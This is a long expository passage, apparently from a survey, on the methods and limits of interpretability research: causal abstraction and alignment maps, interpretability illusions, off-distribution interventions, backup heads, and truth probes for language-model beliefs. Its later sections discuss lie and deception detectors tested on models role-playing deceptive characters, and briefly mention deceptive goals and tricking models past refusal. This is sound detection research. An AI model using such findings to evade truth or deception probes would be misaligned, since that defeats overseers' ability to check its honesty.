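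Sutter and colleagues tested linear maps on two networks, each trained to follow a different known algorithm in its second layer. Given three pairs of objects, the networks had to answer "true" if the middle pair was alike and at least one of the other pairs was too. One algorithm checks whether the middle pair is alike and whether either of the others is, then combines the results. The other checks whether the first two pairs are both alike and whether the last two are both alike, then answers "true" if either check succeeds. With a linear map, the algorithm each network was trained to follow scored about 1.00, while the other algorithm scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. With a flexible map, both algorithms scored nearly 1.00 in both networks.

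The experiment is good evidence that we can use linear maps to tell two algorithms apart when a network stores the variables in a simple way. These networks did so because the training method assigned each variable to particular units. The experiment doesn't show that networks store variables simply without being trained to.

Some networks encode variables nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks that Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the activation along that direction. In a simplified version, an "a" in first place adds 1 along the "a" direction and an "a" in second place adds 0.1. Values of 0.1 and 1.1 therefore mean there is an "a" in second place, while 0 and 1 mean there isn't. No single cut-off separates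 these two groups, so a search limited to linear maps would miss a variable that the network uses.

The same paper reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a variable in such a nonlinear way. But most of the research it cites used linear methods to look for variables, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that none exist. Sutter and colleagues make the related complaint that researchers can't use causal tests to find out whether networks encode things linearly if the tests only make sense on the assumption that they do.

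Linear maps don't completely remove the problem either. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, the score with a linear map roughly followed the model's accuracy during training but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

### Charging for complexity

One could instead allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. In the same model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training and even before it began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Training apparently made the stored information easier to use, which the eight-layer map's scores alone would not have shown.

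Nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, such as whether to prefer 95% with two layers or 100% with eight. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and point out that researchers never settled the same argument about powerful probes.

A penalty for complexity could also fail to rule out maps that contain the algorithm. In the toy network, a map that stored a separate answer for each of the 90 mixed codes would be long. But the map could instead use the algorithm itself to compute U, by taking the largest even number not above n and adding 1 if m is odd. So if an algorithm is simple, a map that contains it may be fairly simple too. Comparing scores for the same kind of map on trained and untrained networks is therefore safer than relying on the map's size alone.

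### Choosing the vehicles or the contents first

Putnam's state A, "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", seems unnatural, and so does the code (3, 6). Perhaps only natural states should count as vehicles. Chalmers chose not to rely on this objection because it is hard to draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective fact.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives an example that is harder to classify. A circuit for the puzzle about pairs has two intermediate units. D₁ records whether the first pair is alike. D₂ computes the final answer from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. So D₁ has no effect, like unit A in the addition network. But we can recode the circuit so that P is D₁ and Q is "alike" when D₁ and D₂ agree. The recoded circuit matches the algorithm that compares the objects in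 each pair and then compares the results. However, to change P without changing Q, we have to alter D₁ and also give D₂ a new rule that depends only on the second pair.

Researchers accept a swap along a rotated direction as a change to one variable, even though it changes several units at once, by amounts that depend on their current values. The recoding can't be rejected just for doing the same. Anyone who rules it out as an unnatural vehicle would have to explain why rotations are natural and this recoding is not.

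Using an independent theory to fix the contents first handles some cases better than others. On a teleosemantic view, which ties content to a history of selection, an untrained Pythia model represents nothing, so its perfect score is irrelevant. In a trained network, however, we still need a map to find out which states training selected and for what. Functionalists who think causal role gives the intermediate states their content can't use this reply. If a state inherits the content of whatever variable it matches, and the map is unrestricted, then the toy network represents whether its digit is odd.

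A more promising approach is to find the parts of a layer without consulting the algorithm. Some methods can recover groups of coordinates that belong together, under certain assumptions about how the data arose, but not the right axes within each group. The choice of axes does no harm, by the theorem of Zaghw and colleagues in the previous section. For example, if U and V are separate groups in the toy network, swapping U from a run on 3 into a run on 6 gives 3, and the roundabout algorithm fails.

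Zaghw and colleagues also transferred edits between independently trained autoencoders in a small experiment on synthetic data, and the edits had roughly the intended effects. It is not yet known whether large language models satisfy the assumptions these methods need.

### Predicting what happens with new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even when the map is very complicated, because a researcher can use the map to produce every effect that the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation.

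People usually want an explanation to cover cases they haven't seen yet. Suppose a child solves the puzzle about pairs with shapes and faces. If the explanation is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided they can tell up from down. Failure would count against the explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard want explanations of networks to predict behavior in new cases too, and would also like them to predict the effects of further training.

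In the toy network, a map that stores its answers in a table does badly by this standard. A table built from the digits 0 to 7 has entries for 56 mixed codes but none for the other 34, which include an 8 or a 9.

The results for Pythia were similar. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested only with names that weren't in the training sentences, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. This is the clearest result in favour of the criterion, because even with a flexible map, the criterion distinguished a network that can do the task from one that can't.

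New examples of the same kind are not a hard enough test of a map, because the map for the untrained pairs network scored over 80% on objects left out of its training. A map that contains the rule for r instead of a table would also work for the digits 8 and 9.

A better test is to predict the network's ordinary answers. The map doesn't affect these answers, because recoding the activations and then decoding them without a swap leaves them unchanged. Jing Huang and colleagues' work on prices in Turkish lira was a test of roughly this kind. But such predictions can't distinguish between two algorithms that give the same answer to every input, as the toy network's two algorithms do.

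Reversible networks with several layers learned nearly perfect maps for most of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried. The troublesome maps therefore seem easier to find in practice than Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest when they say that even such networks could not learn them.

### Several algorithms under one standard

Even a strict limit on maps may leave more than one algorithm. Suppose a network stores three digits separately, as A = x, B = y and C = z, and outputs A + B + C. It could be adding x and y first, or y and z, or x and z. Take 2, 3, 4 as the base and 1, 5, 9 as the source, and swap the first sum that each algorithm stores:

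| Sum that the algorithm stores | Value from the source | Digit left in the base | Output of both algorithm and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| y + z | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| x + z | 10 | 3 | 13 |

A rotation finds each of these sums, and each algorithm has an IIA of 100%. The test gives no more support to the view that the network really adds all three digits at once than to the other descriptions.

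In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that this is a general problem. Several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match several parts of it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Sun and Toneva respond by asking the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, without trying to say what that way is.

The method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its original or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, variants should be closer to each network about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If variants are always closer to their originals, the score is 0.

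Sun and Toneva tested this on hand-written networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the methods sorted the list and two looked for duplicates, with 100 variants of each method. Networks that used the same method scored high when compared with each other. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups. On the task of naming who receives something, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13, while comparisons within the two families scored 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier research that found different mechanisms in the two families.

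The method would be useful if it allowed researchers to study a small model in place of a large one. But it can't distinguish among the three ways of adding, because it doesn't specify an algorithm. It also measures how well a *linear* transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, so it too depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

### The alignment map is also a reader

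An alignment map reads the values of an algorithm's variables from a network's activations. In the toy example, it always reads correctly from U whether the digit is odd, although the network never uses this fact. A causal test is supposed to expose such cases, as it did with the idle unit A, but an unrestricted map also determines what is written back into the network after a swap. Like a powerful probe, a powerful map can compute a property that the network has not computed, but it can also compute the answer.

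Causal tests therefore can't replace an account of how networks encode information. They become informative when something other than the algorithm limits the map between network and algorithm. If the map is restricted to whole units or a fixed rotation, for instance, the effect of swapping activations depends on the network's later layers, so the algorithm's predictions can fail. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% is hard to interpret without knowing which maps the researchers allowed.

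## What can go wrong when researchers intervene on activations?

Restricting the alignment map to something as simple as one direction removes most of the freedom that made false matches easy to find. But intervening along a single direction can still mislead researchers, by producing an effect the network never normally produces or by hiding one it depends on.

### Waking an idle unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a small network that copies a number x from its input to its output. It has three hidden units, which we can call J, K and L:

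- J = x
- K = 0
- L = x
- output = 0 × J + 2 × K + 1 × L

Suppose a network takes an input x and has three hidden units, J, K and L. J varies with x but has no effect on the output. K could affect the output, but it stays at 0 for every input. Only L carries x to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying J from the source doesn't change the output, and neither does copying K, which is 0 in both runs. But a researcher can also treat J and K as the two axes of a plane and replace the base's position along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), with the source's. The base is at (1, 0) and the source is at (5, 0), so the source is 4 × 0.71 ≈ 2.83 further along the diagonal. Moving the base that far along the diagonal adds 2 to each unit. J becomes 3, K becomes 2 and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

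We would expect the same output if the diagonal stored x. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that give the right outputs, so it could easily select the diagonal. But L still holds 1. The difference between the two runs came from J, while the intervention affected the output through K, which no real input changes.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report a case in GPT-2 small. The task is to name who receives something. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out roughly how it does this. In layers 7 and 8, a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to ignore the repeated name and copy the other one. The signal travels along the residual stream,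 a running total to which each part of the model adds its output. Layer 8 also has an MLP, a block of 3,072 units that processes each token separately, but it contributes little to the task.

Makelov and colleagues searched both the MLP and the residual stream for a direction that encodes the order of the names in a prompt. They then swapped activations between prompts that differed only in that order, a swap that should make the model give the wrong name.

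| What they swapped | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: the direction they found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all the activations | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: the direction they found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
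| Residual stream: all the activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The middle column measures preference in log odds. A figure above 100% means that the model gave the wrong name higher odds on average. GPT-2 normally favors the right name by about 33 to 1, so removing 46.7% of the log odds leaves roughly 6 to 1.

The MLP's 3,072 units feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. When the team removed the part of the direction lying in those dimensions, most of the direction's influence disappeared. Swapping the whole MLP's activity didn't help the wrong name either. Similarly, swapping J and K together has no effect in the small network, because K goes back to 0. For the direction in the residual stream, the team removed the part that the three main name-copying heads don't use, and most of the effect remained.

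Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in many MLPs between two communicating parts of a model. They found one even after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers. In a larger GPT-2 model, they also found directions that make the model complete a sentence about one landmark with the location of another. They showed that editing a layer's weights can work in much the same way, so being able to change a fact by editing a layer is weak evidence that the layer stored it.

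### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, think that "illusion" is the wrong word for what are simply facts about how networks distribute information. Their point is easier to see if we describe J and K by their sum and their difference. On every real input, J + K and J − K both equal x, and the output is

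(J + K) − (J − K) + L = x − x + x

In this description, the network holds three copies of x, and two of them cancel. Swapping along the diagonal replaces only J + K, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Nothing in the arithmetic makes J and K more real than their sum and difference.

Makelov and colleagues had already accepted this about the small network. For GPT-2, they argue that attention heads and MLPs perform different functions, so we shouldn't redraw the boundaries between them at will. They also doubt that it is common for strong signals to cancel almost exactly.

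Wu and colleagues also object to the test. L is clearly a good direction, but part of it lies among the directions that don't affect the output. They calculate that if we remove that part, a swap along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject L too.

This figure depends on how researchers do the swap. The remainder of L is an arrow of length 0.45, and using such a short arrow shrinks the change. Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line on which the arrow lies, which gives 5. The diagonal also gives 5, because its remainder lies on the same line. With short arrows, the diagonal gives 2.6, which is better than L. So the objection is sound for the small network, where neither version of the test favours the good direction. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

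The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 than their language suggests. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They treated the 4% as a failure to find anything and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names, whereas Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that a few contributions of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also warn that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half of a model's preference. The warning is fair, but a preference of 33 to 1 is not marginal. Their criticism of the work on facts is stronger, because each direction in that work was fitted to a single pair of facts and would probably not work for others.

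### Which changes count as interventions?

The dispute is partly about whether moving along the diagonal counts as changing the network's stored value of x. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how easily the answer becomes circular. In its dialogue, Sofia says that A causes B and predicts that intervening on B will leave A unchanged. When Omar does something that changes B and A changes too, Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. He keeps trying until the result matches her prediction, but no experiment could prove her wrong if any change in A means that he intervened on it.

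Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four reasonable requirements together lead to this circularity:

- An action that has exactly the effects of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- One action does not count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- An intervention does not create new dependencies between variables.

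One solution is to count only the simplest action that would set the variable, but people may disagree about which action is simplest. In one example, a person chooses among six positions. Two of the three on the left bring a reward and the third brings a penalty. A model predicts that going left brings a reward two times in three. This is correct if going left means picking one of the three with equal probability, but wrong if it means walking to the nearest one, which carries the penalty.

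Likewise, many different activations could count as the network having a certain value for a variable. A researcher who accepts whichever change gives the predicted output is in Sofia's position. Testing a direction on new inputs helps somewhat, but the diagonal would pass that test on every input. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which changes count as setting the variable to that value.

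### Activations that no input produces

We could count only activations that some real input would produce. This excludes the diagonal, since K is never 2 on a real input. But it also excludes copying L, which leaves J at 1 and L at 5 although the two units are equal on every real input. The mismatch is harmless because the output ignores J.

Swapping coordinates between activations often produces points outside the region that the original activations fill, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. The only convex shape that avoids this problem is a box with its sides parallel to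 the axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the search used in the earlier experiment on price limits. For each, they calculated the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the altered activations would have to move to match a set of ordinary ones. In all three cases, it exceeded the distance between two sets of ordinary activations. They stress that this doesn't make the original findings wrong, because whether a departure from ordinary activations is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

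One of their examples shows how it can do harm. Four activations, a, b, c and d, feed into three units:

- R = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- S = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- T = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "yes" if the three units add up to more than 0, and "no" otherwise. It has two "yes" inputs and two "no" inputs. A researcher tries to turn a "no" into a "yes" by adding the difference between the two groups' average activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

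| Input | a, b, c, d | R | S | T | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Yes 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| No 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| No 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| No 1, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| No 2, altered | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Both answers change as intended, but the answer to No 1 changes only because of T, which is inactive on every real input. Someone who looked only at the answers would count this change as a success.

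An alteration can also cause problems that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a third answer becomes possible when a number supplied by the context is high enough. For No 1, that number normally has to exceed 1.25, but after the alteration 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only contexts where the number was below 0.75 would not notice the change.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving altered activations back into the region between real examples of the intended class. In this network, that moves both altered activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the answer goes back to "no". They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the usual range. But this point is exactly halfway between the activations of the two real "yes" inputs, so a point between real "yes" activations can still produce a "no".

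They also added a penalty to the search for directions that grows as an altered activation moves away from the average of real activations with the intended values. In the experiment on price limits, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, a search guided only by a version of this penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the IIA was above 0.99 with or without it. Maps with smaller distances also tended to work better on classes that the search had not used. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones, and an idle unit can still become active when the distance is smaller.

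*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automatically checks how far an altered activation is from the average, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags distances above 2, then labels a flagged change harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference, and "pernicious" otherwise.

Neither cut-off seems reliable. If activations vary independently and normally in 64 dimensions, a typical activation has a distance of about 8 from the average on this measure. Unless the library corrects for the number of dimensions, it will flag almost everything. We would also expect a large effect from a swap that works properly, such as copying L.

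### When another part takes over

An idle unit can hide an effect as well as create one. Consider another network that copies a digit x, with two hidden units:

- G = x
- H = ReLU(x − G)
- output = G + H

In ordinary runs, G holds x, H holds 0, and only G contributes to the output. But if we set G to 0, H rises to x and the output stays the same. Someone who judged G only by removing it would conclude that the network doesn't use it.

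Interchange interventions do only somewhat better. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping G correctly gives 5. But when the base is 5 and the source is 1, G falls to 1, H rises to 4, and the output stays at 5 when it should be 1. Over all 100 pairs of digits, the IIA is 55%. To see what G does, we have to hold H at 0 while we change G. The output then follows G every time.

Language models have similar backups. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports Rushing and Nanda's 2024 finding that later components partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs. Wang and colleagues found backup heads for the task with Mary and John. So a head whose removal does little harm may be unimportant, or it may have a good backup.

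Removing a part can also exaggerate its importance. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing it disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. They attribute this to sudden silencing also disturbing downstream circuits, so its immediate effect doesn't isolate what the region itself does.

Jeurissen and colleagues also saw the effect of silencing area LIP in monkeys fade, but they attributed the recovery to other areas taking over. So a deficit that fades can mean that other areas learned to perform the silenced region's function, or that they only had to adjust to losing its input. Researchers have to record activity in the other areas during the recovery to tell which happened.

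Deleting part of a trained network resembles suddenly silencing a brain area, because the later layers have not adjusted to the loss. Retraining the network afterwards would be more like recovery from permanent brain damage. If the retrained network performed well, we would know that it *can* work without the part, but not whether it used the part before the deletion.

### What a part does and how the parts fit together

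An intervention that neither creates nor hides an effect may still show only that changing a part affects the behaviour, which Hu and colleagues call causal relevance. They distinguish this from the part's causal *role*, the operation it performs, and from *organisation*, how the roles of several parts depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing why language models refuse some requests. If changing a layer's activations makes a model refuse, researchers have shown only that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They may not have found *the* mechanism of refusal, and the change may not work against new ways of tricking the model.

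GPT-2's heads for the order of names are a good case for separating two hypotheses about a role. Suppose that removing these heads makes the model name the wrong person. They might signal *where* the repeated name was, or *which* name it was. Removing them would do harm in either case, but the two hypotheses disagree about swaps. Take "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to" as the base, and copy the heads' activations from one of these sources:

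| Source | Answer if the heads signal the position | Answer if they signal the name |
|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave…" | John | Mary |
| "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary gave…" | Mary | John |

In the top row's source, the repeated name is still John, but it now comes first. If the heads signal position, the model should avoid the first name in the base, which is Mary, and answer "John". If they signal the name, the model should still avoid John.

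Makelov and colleagues made swaps like the one in the top row, but in the residual stream instead of the heads. When they swapped the whole stream after layer 8, the model gave the wrong name 54.8% of the time. The stream therefore can't be carrying only the identity of the repeated name. It may carry both identity and position, and Wang and colleagues found evidence that position makes up most but not all of the heads' signal.

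An individual head may also be the wrong part to study. When Wu and colleagues searched each head in layer 8 separately for the order of the names, the IIA was 0% for every head. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%, while the combined output of all the heads scored about 48%. These results support Hu and colleagues' advice to treat the choice of which part to study as a hypothesis too.

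Researchers often need to intervene on several parts of a system at once to study how it is organised. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues on a motor area in mice. While a mouse waited to respond, neural activity on both sides of its brain predicted the coming movement. Each side might have kept the plan by itself or depended on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity departed from its earlier pattern but soon returned to it. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Apparently either side can keep the plan and restore it in the other.

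The same approach would reveal the backup in the network with G and H. Removing either unit leaves the output unchanged, but removing both reduces it to 0. These removals don't show which unit normally produces the output, so we also have to read the activations in an ordinary run, where G holds x and H holds 0.

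## What would show that a language model believes something?

To find out what each unit did in the network with a backup, a researcher had to read the activations as well as change them. Even that may not be enough to establish a belief, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on what else they believe and want. Two people who believe that a shop closes at six will act differently if one wants to buy bread and the other wants to avoid the owner. A case that a language model believes something can therefore draw on a reading of its activations, the causal role of the states being read, and an interpretation of the whole system.

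### Four standards

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. Many theories of belief don't require such a tag, but Herrmann and Levinstein look for one because a model's behaviour provides less evidence about belief than a person's does. Economists can get people to state the probabilities they really hold by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

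A state counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards:

| Standard | What it requires | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the facts | A probe and an answer key |
| Coherence | Readings fit together logically and survive rewording | A probe, without an answer key |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for every subject | A probe trained on some subjects and tested on others |
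| Use | The model relies on the state as one relies on a belief | Intervention |

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement serves some of the same purpose as charity in Davidson and Lewis. If true beliefs are to explain why a model performs well, most of its beliefs on familiar matters must be true. Lewis asked only for the beliefs that a person's evidence makes reasonable, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this may be more appealing philosophically. But it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading much of the internet. A drawback of requiring accuracy is that answer keys exist only for settled questions, where the true statements are usually also the ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners believe.

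If a probe measures what a model believes, its probabilities should be coherent. Suppose it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Proust was French" 0.8. Then it should give "Paris is not in France" 0.1, and the first two statements joined by "and" something between 0.7 and 0.8. Researchers can check this even when they don't know the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough by itself, because a probe for what most Westerners believe could pass much the same tests.

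Uniformity, meaning that a model represents its judgements in the same form across subjects, is partly a matter of convenience. A model that represented its judgements about cities and about plants in quite different forms might still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe trained on cities wouldn't help with plants. Researchers then couldn't use a probe to find out what the model believes about questions whose answers they don't know themselves.

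Use is the one standard that a probe can't test. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out into the rain. If researchers edit the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model switches to the newspaper, they have some evidence that it was using that state. With beliefs, unlike Othello boards, the effect researchers should expect from an edit depends on the model's goals, which may be unknown. For example, a model with the goal of informing and one with the goal of deceiving both need to represent what is true, but they will write opposite things.

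### Truth and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layers and the training method. It fell even when they trained the classifiers on some other negated sentences. The classifiers were accurate on the original data, but what they detected was not coherent enough to be belief.

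Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success with a linear direction. Shifting a model's activations from the "true" side to the "false" side, or the reverse, could change whether the model labelled a statement true or false. They also found that, in sufficiently large models, a direction learned from one dataset worked on others. These results are evidence of accuracy, some uniformity and use, at least when the model is labelling statements. But the best direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the best one for negated ones, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

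Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in 2024. They found two directions, one that separates true from false statements in general and one that also depends on whether the statement contains a negation. In a simplified version, each direction contributes one number:

| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
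| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two numbers always agree on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those can't learn which one to use. A probe that adds them gets 0 for every negated statement, so it does no better than chance. If the second direction is twice as strong, with values of 2 and −2, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. This explanation fits the drop to around 50%, but not the failure after training on other negated sentences, because that training should have helped a classifier pick out the general direction.

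In the table, the second number is positive exactly when the statement would be true without its "not". A network may need this intermediate result to work out whether the whole sentence is true. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, suggest that a mind that rarely or never used one of its truth directions would be very unlike ours. That would be odd, but finding two directions is no evidence that either goes unused.

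### Whose beliefs does a truth probe read?

Language models can also play characters who get the facts wrong. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception on 15 such characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each question, they collected a correct answer from the model acting as an ordinary assistant and a wrong one from the model in character. They measured how often each probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one; guessing would score 50%.

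This first comparison is too easy, because every wrong answer follows a prompt that sets up a character. A probe could do well by noticing the prompt. The team therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests paired truth with something that a probe might mistake for falsehood:

- *Likelihood*: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the wrong answer more likely.
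- *Character's belief*: the prompt says that a character, Nora, privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
- *Compliance*: the model has to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B, in per cent.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
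|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on bare statements, as in the work of Marks, Tegmark and Bürger | 62.8 | 60.7 | 98.2 | 62.1 | 7.0 |
| Trained on the same statements as an assistant's replies | 89.9 | 88.5 | 100 | 79.1 | 10.5 |
| Reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 90.1 | 32.8 | 100 | 99.3 | 14.1 |
| The team's new probe | 98.0 | 97.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The probes in the first two rows were trained on both negated and affirmative statements, which was the remedy for the earlier failure. They still ranked the wrong answer higher about nine times in ten when the wrong answer was the one that followed instructions. Their training data had no examples that separated saying something true from doing what an assistant should.

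Compliance seems to explain the "Did you lie?" probe's score of only 32.8% better than a correct reading of the *character's* beliefs would. Reading those beliefs could also produce a low score, because a flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is lying, but Nora's belief had almost no effect on this probe. Compliance can't be the whole explanation, because in another model, Gemma 4, the probe passed all three extra tests nearly perfectly and still scored 17.1% after the characters' prompts. Some other property must be causing the probe's errors there.

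The new probe was trained partly on questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, which separates truth from both compliance and likelihood, so its perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. Its 97.6% score is more impressive because its training included no characters such as flat-earthers or medieval physicians. That score suggests that the activations still distinguish fact from error when the model plays a character who mistakes one for the other.

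Von Klinski and colleagues say the probe recovers the model's default belief, the view that the assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. Their scores are evidence about accuracy and uniformity, but not about whether the model uses the information the probe recovers. The earlier ablation study of Gemma-2-9B tested use and found that the model relied on some of the information a truth probe detected.

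### Solving for beliefs and desires together

Even a perfect truth probe would leave out most of what an interpreter wants to know. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers sets the more ambitious goal of working out a network's propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to something that can be true or false, such as the proposition that it is hot outside. Chalmers adapts a problem from Lewis, which was to work out the attitudes of a person, Karl, from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones: the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings.

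The result would be a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, part of it might read:

- Goal: I win this game.
- Judgement, with a probability of 0.8: if I move my queen to f8, I will win.
- Goal: I move my queen to f8.

A complete log of a system's beliefs is impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording mainly the attitudes that are active at the time. In a network, active attitudes would be in the activations, while standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France, would be in the weights.

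The log has to contain whole propositions, not just concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The log also has to record the system's attitude toward each proposition, because believing that a war has started is different from wanting one.

Getting from computational facts to a log requires a theory of which facts give a system which attitudes, and nobody has a complete one. Chalmers expects it to combine information with use, because information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like democracy, and use is often compatible with several contents. As in Lewis's account, the interpreter would look for the set of attitudes that makes sense of the whole system, but the evidence would now include what each internal state responds to and what it does. Researchers could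 also check a log by intervening. If the entries above are right, weakening the judgement about f8 without changing the goal of winning should make the program less likely to move its queen there.

Current methods are a long way from showing that a language model believes something. Researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. If the model had come to believe the new claim, one would also expect it to complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but it did not. Ordinary probes need labelled examples and separate training for each proposition. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly avoided this by training probes for names and for countries, and another that matches names to countries. They could then read off propositions like "Greg lives in Italy". Their method works only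 for a fixed range of propositions, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing from beliefs to goals without independent information about the goals.

### Verdicts on current models

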